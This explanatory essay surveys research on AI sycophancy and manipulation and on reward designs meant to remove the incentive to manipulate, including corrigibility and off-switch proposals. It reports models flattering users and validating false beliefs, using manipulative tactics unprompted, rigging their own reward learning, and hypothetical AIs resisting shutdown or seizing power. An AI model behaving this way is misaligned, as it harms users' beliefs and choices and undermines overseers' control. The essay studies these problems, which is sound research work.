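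A few months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

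OpenAI said in its first announcement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

OpenAI's account supports the idea that ratings can reward flattery outside a simulation, but it can't show how much the ratings contributed. The company had changed several things at once and offered its explanation as an early assessment. It also didn't say how many people had acted on bad advice.

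*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner comparison by researchers at Meta. People using Meta's chatbot could attach a heart to a reply, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

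In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the one trained without them, and the third version received 28% more. If the starting rate was one heart per thousand replies, a 28% increase would raise it to about 1.3 per thousand. The models Meta used to estimate helpfulness and safety gave both versions lower scores than the one trained without hearts.

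The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Too much weight on hearts could also make the chatbot repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing them.

These ratings came from real people, and scoring the chatbot on them moved it away from other things its developers wanted. But an effusive goodbye is much milder than brainwashing, and Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs or wants had changed.

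### What people rate highly in real conversations

Training on ratings is more dangerous if people give good ratings to conversations that mislead them. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for such conversations in 1.5 million chats with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They used Claude models to classify the chats so that nobody had to read private conversations.

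The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values. It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In some conversations, Claude agreed with a user who believed intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner toxic or wrote intimate messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

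About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software development.

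They also found signs that some users had actually been disempowered. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, or about 270, they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The summaries of such cases include broken relationships and financial losses.

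These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot, and others never realise that anything went wrong. The classifier also makes mistakes. Its rating was within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share was also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted a distorted belief, but below average when they seemed to have actually made value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own.

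Sharma and colleagues attribute this difference to regret. Most of the people who had come to believe something false still believed it, so they had no reason to complain. But the signs of inauthentic judgements and actions often included the user saying they regretted them, so low ratings are unsurprising. Later ratings can therefore fail to reflect influence that people haven't recognised, as the example of the happily brainwashed person suggests.

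The ratings can't show that disempowerment caused the approval. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Many users also asked for what they got, such as confirmation of a suspicion or a script for a difficult message. By most accounts, giving people the agreement they ask for isn't enough to count as manipulation, even when the agreement is bad for them.

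Instead of training on raw ratings, many developers use a *preference model*, which estimates how good an answer is, and reward the chatbot based on that estimate. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had the preference model choose the best from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers among those chosen changed little as the groups grew. The preference model didn't favour such answers as strongly as the ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them.

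### How well can AI change people's minds?

An incentive to influence people matters more if the AI is good at influencing them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They first released the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

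In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and were instructed to persuade by providing information.

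| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

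The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

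The experiments measured changes in beliefs and actions, which can also result from good arguments, so they don't show that the AI manipulated anybody. The teacher who changed her mind about the reservoir after hearing about the leaking mains would count the same as the student whose low mood the adviser exploited. The experiments also provide little evidence about the incentive to manipulate, because the researchers told the AI to persuade and did not train it on participants' verdicts.

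But the participants' opinions of their conversations are relevant to a score based on later verdicts. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People who had heard more false claims were just as likely to feel that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied. If the town's council asked residents whether the adviser had been honest and informative, it might therefore learn very little about whether the adviser had told them the truth.

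The date of the survey would matter too. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. If a council surveyed its residents a year later, most of the change in their opinions might have faded, even though the reservoir they had voted for would still be there.

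### Testing for manipulation itself

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with the model, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side, and the rest read one-sided cards.

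The researchers gave two versions of the model the same kind of hidden goal. They told the first to use manipulative tactics and the second not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A separate language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. So the model sometimes used these tactics to pursue a goal without being told to.

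Counting tactics is only a rough way to measure manipulation, because an appeal to fear can be a fair warning, like the photographs the adviser showed the shopkeeper.

Akbulut and colleagues measured the results separately, by asking whether people had changed their beliefs or were willing to sign a petition, seek advice or give up part of a bonus. They call this "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because honest persuasion could have produced the same changes. Talking to the model generally had more effect than reading the cards on questions about investments and policy. Its effect was smallest on health questions, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views.

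The version that used more manipulative tactics was often no more effective than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was promoting, while attacks on an opposing group and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These links are tentative because the researchers looked at many combinations without correcting for chance findings. The funds, supplements and charities were all invented, and the researchers told participants this afterwards, so the study measured no real harm.

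Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to manipulate someone as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds. The town's adviser might try to frighten residents into supporting the reservoir and fail to change their minds. A survey of their opinions at T would then show no effect, although the adviser had treated them as badly as if it had succeeded.

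## Can a comparison or a blocked path repair the score?

Scoring an AI on people's reactions rewards it for changing the people who react. Designers could try to remove that reward without first agreeing on what manipulation is. They could compare each person with how she would have been without the AI's influence and penalise the AI for the difference. Or they could let the AI affect people but design the score so that the AI gains nothing by doing so.

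### The person as she would have been without the AI

Max Harms, who studies how to build an AI that lets people correct it, proposed a penalty of the first kind in 2024. He began with a measure of power, under which Alice has power if the world goes better by her values when she acts on them than when she acts on other values picked at random. Suppose Alice is a queen whose servants read her body language and bring her favourite food no matter what she orders. She gets what she wants, but she has no power over her dinner, because her orders make no difference.

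An AI that only tried to increase people's power might do so by giving them different values. Harms's measure of manipulation therefore combines loss of power with change in values:

manipulation(π) = (1 + L) / sim(P(V|π), P(V|π_0)) − 1

Here π is the AI's policy and π_0 is the null policy of doing nothing. L is the power the person loses compared with the null policy, or 0 if she loses none, and V stands for her values. The function sim is 1 if the two probability distributions over her values are identical, and it falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. One version is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them.

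This works best against outright brainwashing. An AI that made a keen gardener care only about paperclips would get a large penalty, and nobody would have to argue about whether gardening is better than paperclips.

It works much less well in the town with the reservoir. Suppose we count wanting the reservoir as a value, and nobody loses any power. The invented figures below include an adviser who explains the leaking mains so honestly and clearly that most residents turn against the reservoir.

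| Adviser | Chance that a resident wants the reservoir | Similarity | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Plays on fears | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Explains the mains clearly | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The honest adviser gets nearly twice the penalty of the manipulative one, because a good reason changed more minds than fear did.

Harms acknowledged that his measure would discourage an AI from helping people to change in ways they would endorse, even by talking to them about the history of philosophy, and that he knew of no better formula. Byrnes replied in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms had understated the problem, since even plain facts can change what a person wants.

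Harms answered in the comments that he meant only what people want for its own sake. His AI could tell him that a shop was closed, and he would drop his plan to go there, but his values would not change. It shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He admitted that an AI could warp his values with a series of facts, and said this was one of his worries.

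Byrnes then added a note to his essay saying that he might have overstated his objection. He still couldn't use the proposal. He thinks he may know how to give a brain-like AI a few simple, concrete motives, but the difference between a person's plans and her deeper values is too abstract for the methods he has in mind.

Harms's distinction clears the honest adviser, because the residents wanted clean water and low bills before they heard about the mains, and they still do. But it may also clear the manipulative adviser, who has made the farmer think about his herd all day without changing how much he cares about it. The power term might register this manipulation if frightened residents now vote for the reservoir regardless of what they value. It would still miss the adviser's silence about the mains, because the residents wouldn't have known about them without the adviser either.

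### Whose influence belongs in the baseline?

The null policy removes only the AI's own influence. Suppose that, without the adviser, a construction company's advertising would have won the residents over. If the adviser helped them see through the advertisements, their values would move away from the baseline and the adviser would be penalized.

When a commenter raised this problem, Harms agreed and said it was even worse. The AI couldn't let people use its general tools to protect themselves, and in the extreme it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would otherwise have manipulated them. He also imagined that people whose AI did nothing would switch it off and build another one. If the second AI would have brainwashed them, the first would face pressure to produce the same result.

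He suggested fixing this by shortening the comparison. Suppose that every minute the AI has a tiny chance, say one in 10^30, of freezing until the minute ends. We can then ask what the person would value if the AI froze now. A minute's inaction would hardly change her values, so this baseline is roughly what she values already, and the AI could help her fend off the advertisers when she asked.

The choice between initial inaction and stepwise inaction arises here too, with people's values in place of vases. Stepwise inaction would let an AI change someone's values a great deal through small steps, as would asking for approval before and after each change.

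Harms went further than a penalty and proposed that an AI should maximise the power it gives people multiplied by how similar their values are to the baseline. The following year he said that this formula would reward an AI for ruining the world.

The fault lies in a minus sign. The formula measures power using two cases, both involving a person with randomly chosen values. In the first, her action expresses some other set of values, and the formula adds the worth of the result according to those other values. In the second, her action expresses her own values, and the formula subtracts the worth of the result according to the other set. Harms had meant the second case to serve as a zero point.

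Suppose outcomes are worth between −100 and 100. An obedient AI scores about 100 in the first case. In the second, it does what the person wants, which is worth 0 on average by somebody else's values, so subtracting the second score from the first leaves about 100. But a capable AI could tell the cases apart by checking whether the person's action fits her values. It could then obey in the first case and, in the second, produce an outcome that almost anyone would rate at −100. Subtracting −100 raises the total to 200. Real people's actions usually do fit their values, so we would be in the second case and get the bad outcome.

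Harms advised readers to keep the formula only as a warning. He noted that nobody who had read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, though few had checked the mathematics. He still supports the aim behind the formula, and *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) argues for building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. In 2024, Harms had written that he would rather train an AI on carefully selected examples of such behaviour than on an equation. Someone would have to decide which examples showed manipulation, and he suggested starting with uncontroversial ones.

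### What she would conclude with enough time

Byrnes also considers comparing a person with an idealised copy of herself that has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI would be counselling her if it moved her towards the copy's conclusions, and manipulating her if it moved her away.

Unlike Harms's penalty, this approach allows for improvement. If every resident would eventually decide that the town should repair its mains, telling the teacher about the mains counts as counsel, no matter how many minds it changes, but frightening the farmer into wanting a reservoir is manipulation.

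But the council would need to know what the copies would decide, and there may be no definite answer. Byrnes, citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's writing on idealised values, asks whether such reflection has a well-defined result. A person with infinite time might go mad, and the designers would then have to say what to use instead. They would also have to choose the copy's books and company, which could affect what she concluded. Byrnes also asks how many people would eventually reach true beliefs, and whether we would be happy with their conclusions.

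An AI that followed the copy might also ignore the living person. If she told it to stop but it was confident that her copy would tell it to go on, it would have a reason to go on. On the practical side, Byrnes says he has no idea what reward or training could give an AI such an abstract motive.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it judges an influence by its direction. Suppose a resident would, after enough thought, choose to repair the mains. If an adviser falsely told her the dam would collapse, the lie would move her towards that choice, so the rule would treat it as legitimate advice.

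Abram Demski suggested a version that designers might be able to train. They would start with a slow process people trust for changing their minds, and teach a fast, capable AI to predict where it leads. In the town, the slow process might be a month of public meetings. The adviser would learn from the residents' opinions and how those opinions shifted, so nobody would have to supply correct answers about the reservoir. The designers would still have to pick the process. If the adviser could influence the meetings, its predictions could be self-fulfilling.

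Another proposal, which a commenter attributed to the research organisation ARC, replaces the single idealised copy with the future selves who would result from all the actions the AI could take. The AI imagines these selves and takes an action only if they approve of it on the whole. By the commenter's account, each self could ask an honest AI what would happen in the other futures.

This avoids the obvious problem with later approval. An advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The future self who saw it would approve, but she is only one of many. The others never saw it, and they would vote against it after learning where it would lead.

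The result depends on how much weight each future gets. Suppose one experience would make you care much more about cats, and the AI can either give you that experience or shield you from it. If the two futures get equal weight, the commenter expected you to move about halfway toward that greater concern. Equal weight isn't obviously right, because arranging the experience may take far more effort than leaving you alone, or far less.

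In the town, the adviser might be able to have one honest conversation and nine kinds of frightening ones. If all ten are weighted equally, nine out of ten future residents want the reservoir because an adviser frightened them. Under the proposal, people can disregard future selves who went through something clearly not all right. But the council would then have to say which conversations were not all right, and it had hoped to avoid doing that. The commenter expected the scheme to give terrible results at the limit of very superintelligent minds, though perhaps people could hand over to a trustworthy AI before that point.

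### An AI that doesn't mind what people decide

The adviser frightens people because it earns a point when they want the reservoir. Perhaps it should have no stake in what they want. It would supply relevant information without aiming to change anyone's mind, though that might happen as a side effect.

Byrnes thinks this comes close to our ordinary idea of manipulation and has real merits. He rejects it because he hopes advanced AI will discover important and surprising truths, particularly about how to make AI safe, and explain them to us. He doesn't believe that a brain-like AI can explain something novel and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices where a pupil has gone wrong and looks for a better way to put the point. This steers what the pupil believes and, because beliefs and wants are tangled together, what the pupil wants as well.

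One commenter suggested that the AI try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not try to affect what they conclude. If someone understood an argument perfectly and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't try to change their mind. Another commenter would let an AI influence people's beliefs about the questions they ask it, as long as it doesn't consider what they might do as a result. If the AI has a worry of its own, it should leave a note giving its reasons instead of framing the discussion to get its way.

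The council could try this by giving residents a short test on the cost of the reservoir and the odds of a drought, and paying the adviser for their correct answers. The honest adviser would do well, but so would the manipulative one unless the test included a question about the mains. The payment gives an adviser no reason to mention what the test leaves out, so the council has to know which facts matter before it writes the test.

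The explainer may also be wrong. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere conspiracy theorist behaves just like Byrnes's ideal explainer. He wants you to understand, spots the gaps in your knowledge and patiently works on his presentation. An AI in his position would not notice that it was teaching people something false.

### Finding out a goal or choosing one

A mathematical version of indifference concerns AIs that pursue goals while still learning them from people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask only one parent and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker's reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor's, R_D, gives 1.

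If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The child asks the mother, adopts R_B and gets a reward of 10. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change what the agent should expect to learn in this way.

To define the opposite, let P(R|h) be the probability that the process selects reward function R after the history h. The average of the reward functions it might select is

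e(h) = Σ_R P(R|h) · R

The process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the expected value of e(h) doesn't depend on the policy the agent follows from then on. The agent may still learn something unexpected, but it can't shift the average in the direction it prefers.

A stronger condition is that the right reward function is a fact about the world, which the agent can discover and can't alter. Let μ stand for a way the world might be, and let P(R|μ) be the probability that R is the right function in that world. The process is *uninfluenceable* if

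P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) · P(μ|h)

The agent's actions then matter only as evidence about which world it is in. This holds for the child if the parents always agree, because either parent's answer reveals the same fact.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is a half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't rig the result. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career would be banking if the child asked her and medicine if the child asked him, so no fact about that world settles which career is right.

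A chess example makes the danger clearer. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that its reward will favour white is a half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

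A riggable process can even lead an agent to sacrifice reward under every reward function. Suppose asking the mother costs one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the father's 1, although the cost leaves the child worse off as either a banker or a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice if the reward functions were suitably relabelled, and that no unriggable process would.

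### The sealed envelope

The proposed solution is a comparison with another course of events. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour. The AI can write an easy one and put it in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to what was in the envelope an hour ago, the AI can't change it. It also can't change what would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had ever turned it on. It could still put a note in the real envelope, but the note would give it no information about what the envelope would have contained in that case.

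The same trick makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy and define the right reward function as the one the process would have selected if the agent had followed that policy.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a robot on a small board. It could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1 from the total. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as the correct one.

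| What the parents would say | Ordinary robot | True reward | Robot using the default | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
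| Always the same as each other | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary robot has worked out that both parents would say "doctor", but its rule treats the question as open until the robot has asked them. By staying away from them, the robot can keep giving the banker's reward a weight of one half, so it expects 4.9.

The improvement partly follows from the researchers' choice of default, which also determined which answer was correct. They acknowledge that designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even "asking a parent" requires a definition of asking and of a parent. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct an AI after switching it on.

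The town council might tell the adviser to pursue whatever the residents would have voted for if it had never been turned on. The adviser could then gain nothing by changing that imaginary vote. But the residents who cast it have never heard of the leaking mains, so the adviser would be following the wishes of people who don't know the most important fact.

Uninfluenceable learning also leaves the AI with an incentive to manipulate people who stand between it and its goal, even though it removes the incentive to manipulate them into giving it an easier one. Suppose the imaginary vote favours the reservoir, but the town must still hold a real vote before anyone can build it. The adviser's goal is now fixed, and frightening the real residents is a good way to achieve it.

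### Cutting the path through people's minds

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt address this second incentive in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate* if designers would find it hard to say what it should be like and an AI could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their examples include a person's political beliefs. They try to leave the AI with no incentive to control those beliefs, without specifying which beliefs are good.

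They use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the diagram for the town, one arrow runs from the adviser's words to what the residents want, another from what they want to whether the reservoir is built, and a third from the reservoir to the adviser's score. If the adviser also helps the engineers, a separate chain of arrows runs from its design work to the cost of the reservoir and on to the score.

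An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its score. Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by cutting every arrow that carries the action's influence, directly or indirectly, into the delicate part of the world. If the adviser designed a lakeside park so beautiful that people began to want the reservoir, the calculation would have to leave out the park's effect on what they want.

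Nobody cuts anything in the real town. The designers change the calculation, so that it combines the real action with delicate variables as they would have been under a default action:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

Here, a is the action under consideration, ā is the default, and Z_ā is what the residents would have wanted if the adviser had taken the default. The full definition also specifies how the AI will act later, since each choice affects what it can do next.

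If the reservoir is worth 1 and has a 0.6 chance without the adviser, then honest advice, fear-mongering and silence all score 0.6. The adviser gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, but it can still raise its score by making the reservoir cheaper.

Unlike Harms's penalty, the method of Farquhar and colleagues is meant to keep the AI from trying to influence the delicate state without making it try to avoid influencing it. The teacher can hear about the mains and change her mind without the adviser being penalized. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their method with penalties on change itself, including those of Turner and Krakovna and an earlier one by Carroll.

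But the adviser gains nothing by telling her, either. Advice can do good only through its effect on the minds of the people who receive it, so with that path blocked, the adviser can still do useful engineering but has no reason to give advice. The council could reopen part of the path by treating the residents' knowledge as an ordinary part of the world and only their wants as delicate. It could then reward the adviser for what the residents know, as with the test about water. The council would have to decide where knowledge ends and wants begin.

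### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a robot whose task is to get an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary robot does this to earn the 10 points. The researchers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. Under this calculation, pushing the person never clears the short path, so the robot takes the long one.

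They then made the robot act randomly a tenth of the time. Occasionally it knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. Farquhar and colleagues often want this kind of behavior, because an agent should respond to the world as it finds it. But the method only removes the robot's reason to push anyone in, and doesn't give it a reason to pull them out.

The second test used an existing simulation of a recommender system, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who got good recommendations visited more often, which the researchers treated as fair. Users also grew more interested in whatever they saw, and the researchers treated their preferences as delicate.

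The experiment compared three ways of estimating what users' preferences would have been: keeping them as they were at the start, letting each user's favourite topic grow slightly more popular at every step, and simulating the effect of recommending articles at random. All three reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the random recommendations doing marginally best. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

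The drift didn't stop, though. Preferences moved even when the system chose every article at random, because the simulation assumes that people come to like what they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows each user the same topics, so it changes their preferences faster, whether or not it is rewarded for doing so. The simulation doesn't show how strong this effect is in real people. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't say how much drift would have been right, since they had no view of what the users ought to prefer.

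They conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. An example can show that a state isn't stable, but proving that a state is stable remains an open problem. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand a lot of competing pressure. But they also imagine a user who happens to be most interested in the articles that would radicalise him.

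Over more than one step, experiments generally can't reveal the effect along a chosen set of paths, because nobody can watch a town in which the adviser has spoken but the residents' wants have developed as if it had not. The designers therefore also need a simulation of the residents and assumptions about how chance events in the two versions of the town are related. They also have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that Armstrong's counterfactual rewards and the practice of freezing a model of someone's preferences both amount to particular choices of this kind.

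Stability is a strong assumption in the reservoir case. Suppose the council rewards the adviser only for what residents remember about the odds of a drought, and blocks the path through what they want. The adviser may find that people remember the figures best after a story about dying cattle. It would then tell the farmer that story every week, even though his fear adds nothing to its score.

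## Does scoring whole histories solve the problem?

A score on the whole history can deduct points each time the adviser tells the farmer about dying cattle, regardless of how the farmer feels a year later. Designers would then judge the adviser by what happens during the year as well as by how it ends. Researchers disagree about how much this achieves, partly because the phrase "a score on histories" rules out almost nothing.

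### Remaining in control

In the 2021 post *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes looked for a way to build a *corrigible* AI, one that doesn't try to stop people from shutting it off or changing its goals. Such an AI wouldn't disable its off-switch, and would repair it if it broke. It also wouldn't press the switch itself or talk people into pressing it.

Byrnes doubted that an AI that cares only about future states could behave this way. An AI that wants whatever future its overseer would prefer might resist shutdown, kill her, take her brain apart to learn exactly what she preferred, and then bring that future about. Byrnes thought that being able to turn an AI off concerns what happens on the way to a future state.

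He sketched a paperclip-making AI that gives each plan one score for how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and another for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and chooses the plan with the best result.

The word "remain" is essential. If the second idea were that humans will *end up* in control, the AI could take power now and return it much later. Here are some invented marks, averaged with equal weights:

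| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Humans end up in control | Average using "remain" | Average using "end up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one factory under human orders | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Seize power, then return it | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

Byrnes compared remaining in control to going to a football game, a concept that combines what you do now, what you will do later, and what you expect to happen during and after the game. People can easily tell whether a plan fits this concept, although no single moment defines it. He expected future AIs to learn such concepts from books and videos.

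Byrnes answered several objections in the post. A learned concept might break down in strange situations, so he suggested that the AI could deduct points from plans that lead to them, or ask a person. He called this a hard and open question, and said he wouldn't bet his life that "the humans remain in control" is exactly what we want.

The AI would reject a plan to rewrite its own motives or build an uncontrollable successor, because the plan would score low on human control. Such changes could happen by accident, though. Byrnes accepted that an AI that cared about both paperclips and human control would make fewer paperclips than one that cared only about paperclips. He still expected it to be very capable, since people also care about more than results and have invented rocket engines.

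### The switch that nobody presses

A commenter objected that control depends on what *would* happen. You control an AI if it would turn off when you wanted it to. If you never want it to, a list of everything you and the AI did could be the same whether or not the AI would have obeyed.

Byrnes answered by ranking three outcomes. The best is that he doesn't press the switch, the next best is that he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that he presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter replied that this ranking would give the AI a reason to influence whether he pressed it.

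If we score the three outcomes 1, 0.5 and 0, an AI that expects him to press the switch gets 0.5 by obeying and 1 by talking him out of it. Giving the first two outcomes the same score removes that incentive. But the AI also wants paperclips, and it can't make any while off, so it would still rather talk him out of it. The commenter thought people want their attempt to press the switch to *cause* the shutdown, whereas the ranking only requires the two to happen together.

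Byrnes then suggested giving a low score to any history in which the AI disables the switch or manipulates people in a way they don't endorse. This covers talking someone out of a shutdown, but only if designers can say which ways of talking are manipulative. By 2026, Byrnes doubted that a precise definition of manipulation exists.

Goals about what an agent could do, whether or not it does it, are also hard to express as ordinary rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call these goals *modal* and give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". They prove that a reward based only on the current state and action typically can't express such a goal. A record of the agent's path may not be enough either, because an agent could walk the same route through two buildings, only one of which has a way back.

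### What a history can express

Some simpler goals do become expressible once a score can depend on the past. The standard rewards in reinforcement learning, called Markov rewards, depend only on the current step. A designer might want to convey a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that each of these kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can capture.

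One example has two states and two actions in each, which gives four policies. The designer accepts three and rejects the one that takes the second action in both states.

In the town, this could be an adviser that talks to a resident on Monday and again on Tuesday, each time about either the leaking mains or the drought. The council wants the mains to come up at least once and doesn't care when. Let m_1 and d_1 be Monday's rewards for talking about the mains and the drought, and m_2 and d_2 Tuesday's. The three acceptable plans should score the same, so

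m_1 + m_2 = m_1 + d_2 = d_1 + m_2.

The first equality implies that m_2 = d_2. Since the first and last sums are also equal, m_1 = d_1. So d_1 + d_2 equals all three sums, and an adviser that never mentions the mains scores as high as the others. A score on histories can avoid this by awarding one point if the adviser mentioned the mains at least once and none otherwise.

Markov rewards would be enough if the council only needed every acceptable plan to score higher than the unacceptable one. Awarding a point for each mention gives the four plans 2, 1, 1 and 0. The adviser would then bring up the mains on both days, which is tedious but harmless. Skalse and Abate add that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. They care more about ranking all the policies, because training in a complex environment often fails to find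 the best one, and the reward then has to rank the rest sensibly.

Their results also limit how designers could combine Byrnes's two marks. If each mark is a running total of Markov rewards, a single Markov reward can rank policies by a combination of the two only if that combination amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't represent the rule "secure human control up to a set level, and only then maximise paperclips".

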